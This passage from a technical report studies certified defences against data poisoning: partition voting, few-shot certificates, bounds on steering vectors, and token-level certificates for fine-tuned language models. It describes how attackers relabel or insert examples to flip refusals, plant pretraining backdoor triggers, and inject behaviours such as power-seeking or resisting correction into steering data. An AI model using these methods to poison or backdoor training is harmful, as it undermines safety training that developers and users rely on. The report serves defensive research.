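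The number of clean training examples needed to predict an input accurately, n, varies between inputs. Wang, Levine and Feizi give the example of handwritten digits, where a 1 is usually easier to learn than a 6, 8 or 9 and so should be harder to poison. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) supports this with experiments in which attacks succeeded less often on inputs that a cleanly trained model classified with high confidence. A model may likewise tolerate more poison on a blatant request for bomb-making instructions than on a borderline question about household chemicals.

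### How far the proofs go

Wang, Levine and Feizi derive the predicted scaling for three kinds of task. In the easiest, the inputs fall into k clusters and the learner only has to learn each cluster's label. This takes on the order of k examples, and an attacker has to poison about 1/k of the data. Levine and Feizi's one-label-per-model classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s was close to this case.

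In the hardest task, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise each one. Suppose a safety policy consisted of 50 arbitrary exceptions, and each appeared about 20 times in a dataset of 1,000 examples. A learner would need roughly 50 examples for a good chance of seeing any particular exception. An attacker could reverse that exception by relabelling its 20 or so examples, about 2% of the data. In the remaining task, the classes form overlapping bell-shaped clouds.

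A more general argument compares two possible worlds. In one, clean data come from a distribution U and the right answer to some request is to refuse. In the other, they come from V and the right answer is to comply. Let δ be the total variation distance between U and V. Wang, Levine and Feizi prove two facts:

- Telling U from V with any confidence takes at least on the order of 1/δ examples.
- An attacker can make a dataset of N examples from U look exactly like one from V by changing δN of them on average.

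If δ is 1%, a learner needs at least on the order of 100 examples, and an attacker needs to change about 1% of the dataset.

This argument supports the conjecture without proving it, because it gives only a minimum for n. Noisy labels can make n much larger. Suppose a million raters label the same request, and 51% of them correctly mark it "refuse". A majority vote needs about 6,800 labels to be right 95% of the time, so N/n is about 150, but an attacker must flip about 10,000 labels to reverse the majority of the full million. The ratio between these two numbers grows without limit as the split approaches 50–50, so no single constant c can work for arbitrarily noisy data. The same gap appears with heavily overlapping clouds, but not with the clusters or the arbitrary exceptions, where one relevant example is enough to learn the answer.

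Later theory supports the 1/n scaling in the worst case. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) assumed that some rule in a known family fits the original data perfectly. They proved that if an attacker replaces a share η of the examples, the lowest error rate any learner can guarantee is proportional to d × η, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples needed to reach a given error rate is roughly proportional to d, so the tolerable share of replaced examples is again on the order of 1/n.

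*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) settled the case where no rule fits the data perfectly. Poisoning then adds an error on the order of √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors, and the same scaling follows. The learner has to be randomised, because on some noisy data an attacker can drive the error of any deterministic learner close to 100%. Both results concern the hardest data distribution for each learner, so a particular dataset, such as the million labels above, can be more robust.

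### Learning from fewer examples

If the conjecture is roughly right, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) is optimal up to a constant factor, as long as its base models learn from as few examples as possible. The constant matters a great deal for a small dataset, where a factor of ten is the difference between a radius of 5 and a radius of 50. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* also notes that n is usually unknown and hard to estimate.

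Lowering n should then raise the radius in proportion. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this with data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of each image. Augmented base models matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of the data on German traffic signs. The developer could use more shards, so the attack size that DPA could certify roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

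Pretraining can lower n much further. A network that has learned to separate dogs from cats, or dangerous requests from harmless ones, needs only a few labels to learn what the developer wants done with each group. Better features also make attacks harder in practice. In one experiment in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, a linear classifier learned to tell ships from trucks using features from a network trained on neither. The longer that network had trained on other images, the less damage poisoning did to the classifier, with a correlation of −0.99.

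The number of features also matters, because a linear classifier on p features has a VC dimension of p + 1. With 4,000 features and 1,000 examples, Hanneke and colleagues' worst-case limit allows an error rate of 100% after a single replacement. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in experiments, where models with more parameters were more expressive but also more vulnerable to attack.

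### Certificates from five or ten examples per class

*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) presents a certified classifier for very small datasets. It uses a frozen pretrained model, which turns any input into a list of features, and a few labelled "support" examples of each class. To classify a new input, FCert measures the distance between its features and those of every support example. Within each class, it discards an equal number of the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest. It then assigns the input to the class with the smallest average.

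Suppose the developer has five requests the model should refuse and five it should answer, and FCert keeps only the median distance in each class.

| Class | Distances to the new request | Middle distance | With one poisoned example in the class | With two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | At most 4 | At most 5 |
| Comply | 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | At least 6 | At least 4 |

On clean data, the model refuses because the middle distance to the "refuse" examples, 3, is less than the middle distance to the "comply" examples, 7. The attacker's best move in the "refuse" class is to replace the nearest example with a distant one, which raises the middle distance from 3 to 4. The best move in the "comply" class is to replace the farthest example with a near one, which lowers the middle distance from 7 to 6. With one poisoned example in each class, the model still refuses, since 4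 is less than 6. With two in each class, the distances could become 5 and 4, and the model would comply.

An attacker with at most two poisoned examples cannot change the answer, however the examples are divided between the classes. With three in one class, the attacker would control most of that class and could set its median distance to any value. Wang, Zou and Jia prove that these radii are exact, meaning that some attack with one more poisoned example can change the answer or force a tie.

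The N/(2n) limit also applies to FCert. Good features let it learn from as few as one example per class, so with C classes, n is C. If each class has K examples, N is C × K and the limit is K/2. No amount of pretraining can protect a class once half of its examples are poisoned, if the classifier relies on those examples alone.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adds written labels as a source of information that an attacker cannot change by tampering with the support examples. Its method, LeFCert, uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text with the same set of features. LeFCert combines an image's distances to the support examples with its distance to a written label, such as "a photo of a dog". The table gives certified accuracy for five classes with ten support examples each. The columns give the total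 number of examples that the attacker may replace.

| Dataset | Method | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS (everyday objects) | DPA | 88% | 86% | 60% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet (varied photographs) | DPA | 88% | 82% | 66% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% |
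| CUB200-2011 (bird species) | DPA | 94% | 92% | 66% | 0% |
| CUB200-2011 | FCert | 96% | 88% | 66% | 0% |
| CUB200-2011 | LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so one image changes it by two percentage points. The K/2 limit predicts the drop to zero at five. In a larger test with 500 CIFAR-FS images and four replacements, FCert certified 37% and LeFCert 90%. A collective certificate raised LeFCert's figure to 94%.

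Lai and colleagues exceeded the limit only by assuming the attacker could make only tiny edits. They averaged each image's features over many noisy copies, so a small edit could change the features only slightly. When they added a second network to remove the noise, their method certified 48% of Tiered-ImageNet images against seven edited examples. Certifying 50 images took about an hour, compared with five seconds for LeFCert, and the certificate would not cover a contractor who writes an entire example.

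These methods choose between fixed classes, so a filter that decides whether a language model should refuse could use them directly. Wang, Zou and Jia certified a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by topic, but neither team tested refusals.

### Trusting the pretrained model

Both certificates treat the pretrained model as fixed and clean. If an attacker has tampered with it, the proof remains valid, but the answer it certifies may be wrong. For example, a trigger phrase planted in pretraining could give a dangerous request the same features as a harmless one. The classifier would then comply, and the certificate would guarantee that no small change to the support examples could make it refuse.

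Wang, Zou and Jia assume that the model comes from a trusted provider. They argue that known targeted attacks on pretraining change the features of only a few inputs, while broader attacks require control of the entire pretraining set. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is high average accuracy over many inputs, but it is less reassuring for safety, where an attacker may need only one request to succeed.

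Relying on pretraining means trusting a dataset that nobody can check in full, rather than one that a developer can curate. Language models learn from text that millions of strangers wrote, and a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor. A developer could extend the voting guarantee to pretraining by splitting that text too, but ten votes would require ten separately pretrained models, each trained on a tenth of the data.

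There is also a limit to how much pretraining can help. A classifier that used only the written labels would be immune to poisoning of the support examples, because it would learn nothing from them. The more a safety policy differs from what the pretrained model knows, the more the developer has to rely on the support examples.

### Reading the whole dataset

A developer might argue that a small radius is enough for a small dataset, because people can read all of it and control where it comes from. At a minute each, one person could read 1,000 examples in about 17 hours, but nobody could read a whole pretraining corpus. Wang, Zou and Jia acknowledge that an attacker may be unable to poison a few examples from a trusted source.

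A certificate can cover poisoned examples that a careful reader misses. Suppose a reader spots each bad example 95% of the time. If an attacker inserts 100, about five will get through on average, and a radius of five would cover them about six times out of ten. This assumes that the reader's mistakes are independent, but a reader who cannot see what is wrong with one poisoned example will probably miss the other 99 as well. Wang, Zou and Jia found it very hard to spot poisoned images that carried correct labels, and the experiments on hidden traits showed similar problems with text. Reading also cannot show that an attacker has deleted examples, unless the developer has a record of what the dataset should contain.

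A developer who knows who wrote each example can get a stronger guarantee by putting all of one person's work in the same shard, so that each contributor can affect only one vote. With 1,000 examples from 50 people in ten shards, a unanimous vote would survive at least four corrupt contributors, even if each had poisoned all 20 of their examples. This requires reliable records of authorship, a way to stop anyone contributing under several names, and enough independent contributors to fill the shards. If a single AI model generated the whole dataset, there is only one contributor, and splitting its output into shards gives no protection against a fault in that model.

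## Can a steering vector be certified?

A developer can prove how far tampering could have moved a steering vector, but that proof does not establish how the steered model will behave. The vector v is the average, over N contrast pairs, of the difference between the two texts' activations, usually recorded at the last token, so each pair's effect on v is easy to work out by hand. To steer the model, the developer adds αv to its activations, where α sets the strength. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* describes the common version of the method, in which αv is added at every token the model generates.

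### A bound on the vector

The certificate below was derived for this report and is not a published result. The developer first picks a length R and clips the activations, shortening any that are longer than R to length R without changing their direction. The developer should choose R using text outside the suspect data, because an attacker could otherwise influence it.

Replacing one pair changes two activations. Each clipped activation lies within a distance R of zero, so it can move by at most 2R, and this moves the average by at most 2R/N. The two changes together move v by at most 4R/N. If an attacker replaces m pairs and v becomes v′, then

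‖v′ − v‖ ≤ 4mR/N

where ‖·‖ means length. As long as this distance is less than the length of v, the vector turns by at most

arcsin(4mR / (N‖v‖))

The bound works in both directions, so a developer who has a poisoned dataset can apply it using the length of the vector computed from that dataset. The clean vector must then lie within the stated angle of the poisoned one.

The table assumes that v is half as long as R, in which case the formula becomes arcsin(8m/N).

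| Pairs in dataset (N) | Pairs replaced (m) | Largest movement, as a share of v's length | Largest turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 40% | 24° |
| 20 | 2 | 80% | 53° |
| 20 | 3 | 120% | No limit |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.8% | 0.5° |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8% | 4.6° |
| 1,000 | 50 | 40% | 24° |
| 1,000 | 100 | 80% | 53° |
| 1,000 | 125 | 100% | No limit |

For a steering vector, only the share of replaced pairs matters, so a dataset 50 times larger tolerates 50 times as many replaced pairs. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share.

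A developer may get a tighter bound by clipping the difference within each pair instead. *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment* (Goel, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this to protect the privacy of the people whose data are in the pairs. If no difference is longer than C, replacing m of the N pairs moves the average by at most 2mC/N. The two texts in a pair are nearly alike, so C can usually be much smaller than R. In the best case, every difference has length C and points the same way, and the attacker can turn the vector by at most arcsin(2m/N). Replacing one pair out of 20 would then turn it by at most 6°, and the bound would hold until the attacker had replaced half the pairs.

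### What corrupted pairs did in tests

In March 2026, Anderson and colleagues measured how much damage corrupted pairs do in practice. They tested three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and six behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, preferring short-term rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive, and resisting correction. They computed each vector from 800 pairs, then gave the steered model 200 multiple-choice questions and measured how strongly it preferred the answers that showed the behaviour.

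They corrupted the pairs in three ways:

- **Random corruption** replaced pairs with strings of random characters.
- **Mislabelling** swapped the two texts in a pair, so that the text with the behaviour counted as the one without it.
- **Coordinated corruption** replaced pairs with ones that taught a different behaviour.

Steering mostly withstood all three kinds of corruption until 10–20% of the pairs (80 to 160 of 800) were corrupt. Random corruption had little effect even at 40%. It shortened the vector but hardly changed its direction.

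Mislabelling also mainly shortens the vector, because each swapped pair contributes the opposite of what it should. If a share η of the pairs is swapped at random, the vector shrinks to about (1 − 2η) times its original length. With 20% of pairs swapped, it keeps about 60% of its length, and with 40% swapped, about 20%. Anderson and colleagues point out that a developer can undo most of this by retuning the strength α.

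Coordinated corruption did the most harm because it also changes the vector's direction. If u is the vector for the injected behaviour, the result is roughly (1 − η)v + ηu. The damage was worst when the two behaviours' vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions. Coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction had a cosine similarity of −0.67, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. If the two vectors are equally long, injecting 10% turns the result by about 5°, 20% by 13° and 40% by 42°. The certificate allows a turn of up to 53° when 10% of the pairs are replaced, so this attack is far from the worst case the proof allows.

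In most of these tests, coordinated corruption both weakened the intended behaviour and strengthened the injected one, but pairs that taught resistance to correction did not make the two larger models more resistant. When the behaviours were similar, such as seeking power and seeking wealth, the intended behaviour changed less and sometimes grew stronger, but the model still picked up some of the injected one. A developer who tests only the intended behaviour would miss this. A short test of general knowledge would not reveal it either, because corruption barely changed the scores.

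These results do not show that a dataset with 10% bad pairs is safe, because Anderson and colleagues randomly chose which pairs to corrupt and took the injected pairs from existing datasets.

### A more robust average

Since the vector is a difference between two averages, the natural fix is to compute averages that outliers cannot easily shift. *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions* (Lee and Valiant, 2022) presents a simple estimator that starts from a rough estimate of the data's centre, discards the points farthest from it, and averages the rest. Anderson and colleagues describe a softer version that gives distant points less weight. They applied it separately to the activations with the behaviour and those without it, then subtracted one average from the other.

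This restored most of the lost performance. With up to 30% random corruption, the repaired vector steered as well as one computed from the clean pairs alone. It did almost as well with injected behaviours that pointed the opposite way and with mislabelling, except at 40% mislabelling. The repair changed almost nothing when the data were clean.

The estimator worked less well when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose five genuine activations have the values 0, 8, 10, 12 and 20, which average 10, and an attacker adds two more. The estimator discards the two values farthest from the average of all seven.

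| Values added by the attacker | Ordinary average | Average after discarding two values |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 18.6 | 10.0 |
| 13 and 13 | 10.9 | 11.2 |

The estimator recovers the right answer when the attacker's values are far from the genuine ones, because it discards them. When they lie among the genuine values, it discards the genuine values 0 and 20 instead, and the result is worse than the ordinary average. Anderson and colleagues saw the same failure when they injected power-seeking pairs into a wealth-seeking dataset. The estimator treated genuine activations as outliers, and the vector ended up closer to power-seeking than it would have been without the estimator.

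Corruption still had a clear effect with 8,068 training examples instead of 800, and the estimator removed only part of that effect.

### What the theory of robust averages requires

Statisticians have proved strong guarantees for averages of corrupted data, under a threat model close to the one used for poisoning certificates. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes a version of this model in which an attacker inspects the data and replaces a fraction ε of the points with any values they choose.

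High dimensions make this attack powerful. Suppose clean data have a standard deviation of 1 in each of d = 4,096 dimensions, a typical size for the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model. Most clean points lie about √4,096 = 64 from the true average. An attacker who puts 10% of the points at that distance, all in one direction, shifts the ordinary average by 6.4. Each bad point is as far from the centre as a clean one, so no single bad point looks unusual.

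Such points stand out as a group because they raise the variance along their shared direction from 1 to about 370. Robust methods find the direction with the greatest variance, remove points far along it, and repeat until no direction has abnormal variance. The remaining error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. For bell-shaped data it is on the order of ε√ln(1/ε), or about 0.15 with 10% corruption. For data known only to have limited variance, it is on the order of √ε, or about 0.32. No method can do fundamentally better under those assumptions.

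Diakonikolas and Kane call one of these results a certificate. It guarantees that the ordinary average is accurate if no direction has too much variance and the clean data are "stable". Stability means that removing any small share of the clean points would barely change their average or their variance in any direction. A developer who has only the poisoned data cannot check stability and has to assume it. The bound of 4mR/N does not need this assumption, but it is usually much looser.

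The theory also requires far more examples than dimensions. With d dimensions and a corrupted fraction ε, bell-shaped data requires on the order of d/ε² examples, which is about 400,000 for 4,096 dimensions and 10% corruption. Data with limited variance requires on the order of d/ε, or about 40,000. Steering datasets usually have between 20 and 1,000 pairs, and sometimes a few thousand.

With so few examples, even clean data look abnormal. If 800 clean points have a true variance of 1 in every direction, their measured variance will still be about 10.6 in some direction by chance. A filter that expects a value near 1 will keep discarding good points. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) demonstrated this with 500 points, 10% of them corrupt, in 500 dimensions. The ordinary average had an error of 2.47, and a standard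 filter raised it to 13.49. Adjusting the filter's threshold for the number of dimensions per example reduced the error to 1.07, about what the clean points alone would give.

Their adjustment still assumes bell-shaped data, which real activations may not be. Anderson and Phillips also took 400 sentences about farmland, mixed in sentences about fields of study, and averaged the representations of the word "field". The adjusted filter failed badly, while quantum entropy scoring, which uses many directions at once, almost matched the clean average. But on steering data, Anderson and colleagues found that quantum entropy scoring often detected no outliers at all. An estimator's success on one set of activations is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

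Lee and Valiant's theorem cannot provide the missing guarantee, because it assumes independent samples that nobody has tampered with. Even at its loosest settings, it also requires about 28 billion samples and an effective dimension (the total variance divided by the variance in the most variable direction) above 100 million. The effective dimension can never exceed the actual dimension, so the theorem does not apply to activations with 4,096 dimensions. Lee and Valiant did not try to optimise these constants, but the evidence that the estimator works for steering is still empirical.

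### Small edits to every pair

In June 2026, Aidakhmetov and colleagues reported that small edits across a 20-pair dataset could make a benign steering vector weaken a model's refusals.

A certificate that counts changed examples gives no protection against an attacker who edits every pair. The attacker's budget is then m = N, and the formula limits the vector's movement only to 4R, twice the maximum length of a clipped vector.

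A different certificate could assume a limit on the size of each edit instead of the number of edits. If no activation moves by more than ρ, each average moves by at most ρ and the steering vector v by at most 2ρ. If v is half as long as R and ρ is 5% of R, v can turn by at most about 12°. This limit doesn't depend on N, so collecting more pairs would not improve it if the attacker could edit those too.

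ρ is hard to find because an attacker edits words, and changing one word can move an activation by very different amounts depending on the sentence. The developer would need to bound the effect of every permitted edit on the model's activations. Comparing the texts with trusted originals would be simpler, but a developer who has those originals can use them instead.

### From the vector to the model's behaviour

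Even a small change in a steering vector's direction can matter if it is in a harmful direction. Suppose a formatting vector v has no component along the direction that weakens refusals. If v is half as long as R and computed from 20 pairs, replacing one pair could add a component along that direction up to 40% as long as v. With 1,000 pairs, the maximum is 0.8%. Steering multiplies this component by α and, in the common version of the method, adds it at every generated token.

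How large a component the vector can tolerate depends on the rest of the model. Anderson and colleagues tested this by inserting artificial outliers directly among the activations to rotate the vector by chosen angles. Steering weakened as the angle increased, but results varied widely between trials. The researchers suggest that steering works within a cone of directions around the original vector. They measured the cone's width empirically, and it may differ for another prompt or behaviour.

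A model may also respond unevenly to steering. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a model's later layers pull disturbed activations back towards regions, or basins, that produce coherent text. If this is right and steering works by moving activations from one basin to another, the model could absorb a fairly large error in the vector when the activation stays inside its basin, while a small error near a boundary could change the answer.

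The length of the vector matters as well as its direction. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that developers tune the steering strength α by trial and error, and that too little steering has no useful effect while too much degrades the model. A certificate on the angle alone would miss an attack that changed only the vector's length. The bound on ‖v′ − v‖ covers changes in both length and direction.

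A vector can also be wrong without any tampering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. A standard averaging method's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for that topic. Even if a certificate guaranteed that an attacker had not moved this vector far, the vector would still mostly represent the topic.

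One way to reach a guarantee about behaviour is to add noise to the vector. Goel and colleagues add Gaussian noise for privacy, but the formula behind RAB, which adds the same kind of noise to training images, would work here too. The developer would draw many noisy copies of the vector, run the model with each, and take the most common response to a prompt. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, each pair's difference has a length of at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in every dimension, and the developer steers at five layers. Replacing m of 1,000 pairs then moves the five vectors by a combined distance of at most

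√5 × 2m/1,000 ≈ 0.0045m

If 99% of the noisy copies lead to a refusal and 1% to compliance, the refusal can hold up to a distance of about 0.047, which covers ten replaced pairs. For Goel and colleagues' smallest dataset, 290 pairs about accepting correction, the same split covers three replaced pairs. With a split of 90% to 10%, the figures fall to five pairs and, for the smallest dataset, one. These radii, like the bound on the vector, were calculated for this report and are not results from Goel and colleagues.

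In 4,096 dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 1.28, while the vector's length is at most 1. Goel and colleagues nevertheless report that noisy steering did nearly as well as ordinary steering on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, neither kind of steering had much effect in some cases. When GPT-4 rated a Llama model's answers for refusal on a ten-point scale, the average was 7.86 without steering, 7.98 with ordinary steering and 7.88 with noisy steering. If a vector has so little effect, the votes may agree only because the unsteered model would have given the same answer.

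The developer could also use voting, by computing a separate vector from each shard of the pairs, running the model once with each vector, and taking the majority response. This requires no training, and a vector can come from a single pair, so 20 pairs could fill 20 shards. The radius still cannot exceed half the number of shards. If an attacker could replace pairs but not insert or delete them, a unanimous vote would withstand at least nine replacements. But unanimity may be hard to achieve. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), the effect of steering varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer. Vectors computed from single pairs are likely to vary more than averages over hundreds.

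## Can the text of a fine-tuned language model be certified?

In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker certified text from fine-tuned language models with up to 4 billion parameters. They guaranteed that, on average, the first six to eight tokens of a response would stay the same after a single change to the training data. Their method extends Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each shard of the training data, and the copies vote on the output.

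### Why text is harder to certify than labels

A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, but a language model can write an enormous number of texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens. If each copy voted with a full response, 20 copies could refuse in 20 different wordings, and each wording would get one vote. The general framework from Rose and Oprea still assumes a fixed set of classes.

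Voting on one token at a time avoids this problem, since models often agree on the next word when continuing the same text. But each token depends on the ones before it. If poisoning changes the first word from "Sorry" to "Sure", every later vote follows different text, so the votes counted after "Sorry" no longer apply.

Ghitu and Wicker therefore define stability and validity for each position in the text. Token i is stable at budget k if no k changes to the training data can alter it. For validity, the defender first specifies a harmful phrase, t₁ to t_T. The copies receive the prompt followed by the first i − 1 tokens of that phrase. Position i is valid at budget k if no k changes to the training data can make tᵢ win the vote. For example, if the phrase is "mix bleach with ammonia" and each word is one token, the third position is valid at budget k if no k changes can make "with" win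 the vote after "mix bleach".

### How an attacker would move the votes

DPA's formula already gives the number of changes that could alter a single token. Validity can withstand more changes, because the attacker has to make one particular token win. Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), an algorithm by Ghitu and Wicker, calculates the smallest number of changes that could make that token win.

Like DPA, TPA assumes that one changed example gives the attacker full control of one copy's vote. The attack that needs the fewest changed examples moves votes from the leading token to the harmful one. Once the top two tokens are tied, the attacker takes votes from both in turn, then from the top three once those are tied, until the harmful token is ahead.

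Suppose 20 copies vote on the first word of an answer about cleaning a kitchen counter. Twelve vote for "You", six for "To" and two for "Mix", which begins the advice to mix bleach with ammonia. Ties go to the word listed first. The attacker's best way to change the word is to move votes from "You" to "To". Three moves produce a 9–9 tie, which "You" wins, so the attack needs four. Making "Mix" win takes six moves from "You" to "Mix", because five leave the totals at 7, 6 and 7, and "You" wins that tie too. The certificate covers three changes for stability and five for validity.

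| Votes for "You", "To" and "Mix" | Changes needed to alter the word | Changes needed for "Mix" to win |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 6, 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 10, 9, 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 20, 0, 0 | 11 | 11 |

The second row shows the benefit of certifying validity. A single change can turn "You" into "To", which is harmless, but turning it into "Mix" requires seven. Five changes would put "Mix" ahead of the leader, "You", but TPA also counts the votes that the attacker must take from "To".

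The published formula returns the total number of votes at which the target draws level, including those it had before the attack. In the first row, that total is seven, and the target started with two. The radius will be too large unless the developer subtracts the starting votes.

### From one token to a whole response

Sequential certification computes a radius for every token and takes the smallest. Suppose the first four tokens of a refusal can withstand seven, five, six and three changes to the training data. An attack with three changes cannot alter the first token, so the copies vote on the second token after the same text as before. The attack cannot alter the second token either, and the same reasoning applies to the third and fourth, so all four tokens are stable against three changes. The proof requires each copy's vote to depend only on its shard and the text so far, so any random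 sampling has to use fixed seeds.

The smallest radius is a cautious choice for validity, because an attacker who wants the whole harmful phrase has to win the vote on every token. If the phrase's three tokens can withstand two, nine and four changes, no attack with nine or fewer changes can produce the phrase at the start of the response. The sequential certificate covers only two changes because it also applies when the model has already begun the phrase for some other reason.

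Token-by-token voting is slow because every copy has to wait for the others after each token, so a response of 100 tokens takes 100 rounds. Phrase-level certification reduces the number of rounds by letting each copy generate several tokens before each vote, and the most common string wins. With five tokens per phrase, the same response takes 20 rounds. Longer phrases split the vote, since outputs that differ by one word count as votes for different strings.

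In Ghitu and Wicker's tests with five-token phrases, the guarantees for the first ten tokens were similar to those from token-by-token voting. Later phrases had larger radii because many copies were by then giving the same stock refusal. Ghitu and Wicker think small shards strengthen this tendency. The agreement makes certification easier, but it doesn't help a user whose harmless question gets the stock refusal.

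The multi-turn certificate applies one poisoning budget to several prompts. Suppose a user who has received the bleach advice replies, "Are you sure?" The attack succeeds only if the model confirms the advice, so the same poisoned data must make the harmful answer win both votes. Like DPA's collective certificate, the multi-turn certificate guarantees that a minimum number of answers would stay safe but does not identify which ones.

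### Choosing a software tool

Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment certified which software tool an agent would call. They divided 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100, then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each shard with LoRA. They counted a call to any other valid tool as harmful.

| Version | Correct tool | Median radius | Time per request on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
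| Original model | 40% | None | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 copies, LoRA in every layer | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |
| 500 copies, LoRA in the last three layers | 54% | 163 | About 25 seconds |

Ghitu and Wicker define the radius as the smallest number of changes that might succeed, so a radius of 249 guarantees robustness to 248 changes. That is almost the maximum possible with 500 votes, and about 0.5% of the dataset.

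The system chose the wrong tool about a third of the time, so the median radius of 249 does not measure certified accuracy. If the median includes those wrong choices, it follows only that at least about 17% of requests had both a correct answer and a radius of 249 or more.

Choosing among 150 tools is closer to classification than to open-ended writing, so the copies can agree more easily. The radius also depends on having 50,000 examples. With 1,000 examples and shards of the same size, it could not exceed five.

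### Refusals learned from preference data

In a second experiment, closer to safety training, Ghitu and Wicker divided the HH-RLHF dataset into 20 shards and trained copies of three open models using direct preference optimization (DPO). HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public collection of human judgments about which of two responses is more helpful or less harmful. DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

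They paid particular attention to the first token, because many attacks work by replacing an opening such as "Sorry" with "Sure". Each cell in the table gives the result for one change to the data, followed by the result for nine. The horizon is the average number of tokens the certificate covers. The run-off rows use Run-Off Election, in which the copies choose between the two most popular tokens.

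| Guarantee | OLMo, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B | Qwen 1.5, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token stable, DPA | 94.6%, 45.5% | 86.3%, 9.6% | 91.8%, 22.5% |
| First token stable, run-off | 100%, 62.0% | 100%, 42.4% | 100%, 53.9% |
| Stability horizon, DPA | 6.14, 0.50 | 5.75, 0.25 | 6.30, 0.45 |
| Stability horizon, run-off | 8.09, 0.80 | 8.31, 0.78 | 7.96, 1.30 |
| First token valid, TPA | 100%, 54.8% | 100%, 26.2% | 100%, 38.6% |
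| Validity horizon, TPA | 20.78, 9.21 | 20.49, 8.19 | 25.43, 8.56 |

Nine changes is close to the limit for 20 shards. For validity, the harmful text was the helpful but potentially unsafe response in each pair. At each position, the copies saw the opening of that response and voted on how to continue it. A validity horizon of eight therefore means that the votes resist this one response for about eight tokens, not that any eight tokens the model writes will be harmless.

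Against nine changes, the run-off protects the first token on more prompts than TPA does, even though it makes the stronger guarantee that the token cannot change at all. TPA protects more prompts against five changes. A token that cannot change cannot become the harmful one, so developers who want to protect refusals against large attacks may do better with the run-off. The comparison is not exact, because Ghitu and Wicker sampled tokens slightly less randomly in the validity tests.

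### One budget for 100 prompts

The reported validity results are much better when one attack has to cover a batch of 100 prompts. With nine changes, first-token validity is between 92.6% and 99.0%, and the validity horizon is 21 to 23 tokens. Attacking the prompts as a batch makes much less difference to stability.

These validity figures are hard to reconcile with the results for single prompts. With seven changes, TPA could not protect the first token on 17% of OLMo's prompts and 34% of Gemma's. The proof assumes that an attacker who corrupts a shard controls its vote on every prompt. If 13 copies vote to refuse and the other seven votes are scattered among tokens other than the harmful one, the attacker can make the harmful token win by corrupting seven well-chosen shards. Corrupting nine shards at random would work about 90% of the time.

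The chance is above 75% for every pattern of votes that seven changes can overturn. A single attack on nine shards should therefore be able to change at least 13 of every 100 prompts for OLMo and 25 for Gemma. The reported certificates allow for one in 100 for OLMo and about five for Gemma.

The published optimization problem may explain the discrepancy. It lets the attacker use only shards that already vote for the harmful token, while the accompanying proof describes the opposite rule. Until someone resolves this, the single-prompt figures are safer to rely on. They are also the relevant figures for an attacker who wants one dangerous answer and can use the whole budget to get it.

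### What happened under a real attack

Ghitu and Wicker also tested the vote against an attack adapted from Fu and colleagues. The attack poisoned 10% of the preference pairs so that the models would mention immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla when a prompt ended with "What do you think?" It was weaker against the vote of 20 copies than against a single model in all 24 settings tested. In the setting where it worked best, it raised OLMo's mentions of Tesla by 48.9 percentage points in the single model and 5.7 points in the vote.

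The certificates cover at most ten changes, and an attack on 10% of the pairs would reach every shard, so they do not explain this result. Voting probably helps because a planted word appears only if many copies predict it at the same point. The amount of training may matter too, since each copy trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000. Testing a single model after 250 steps would show how much of the improvement came from voting.

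### What a few tokens protect

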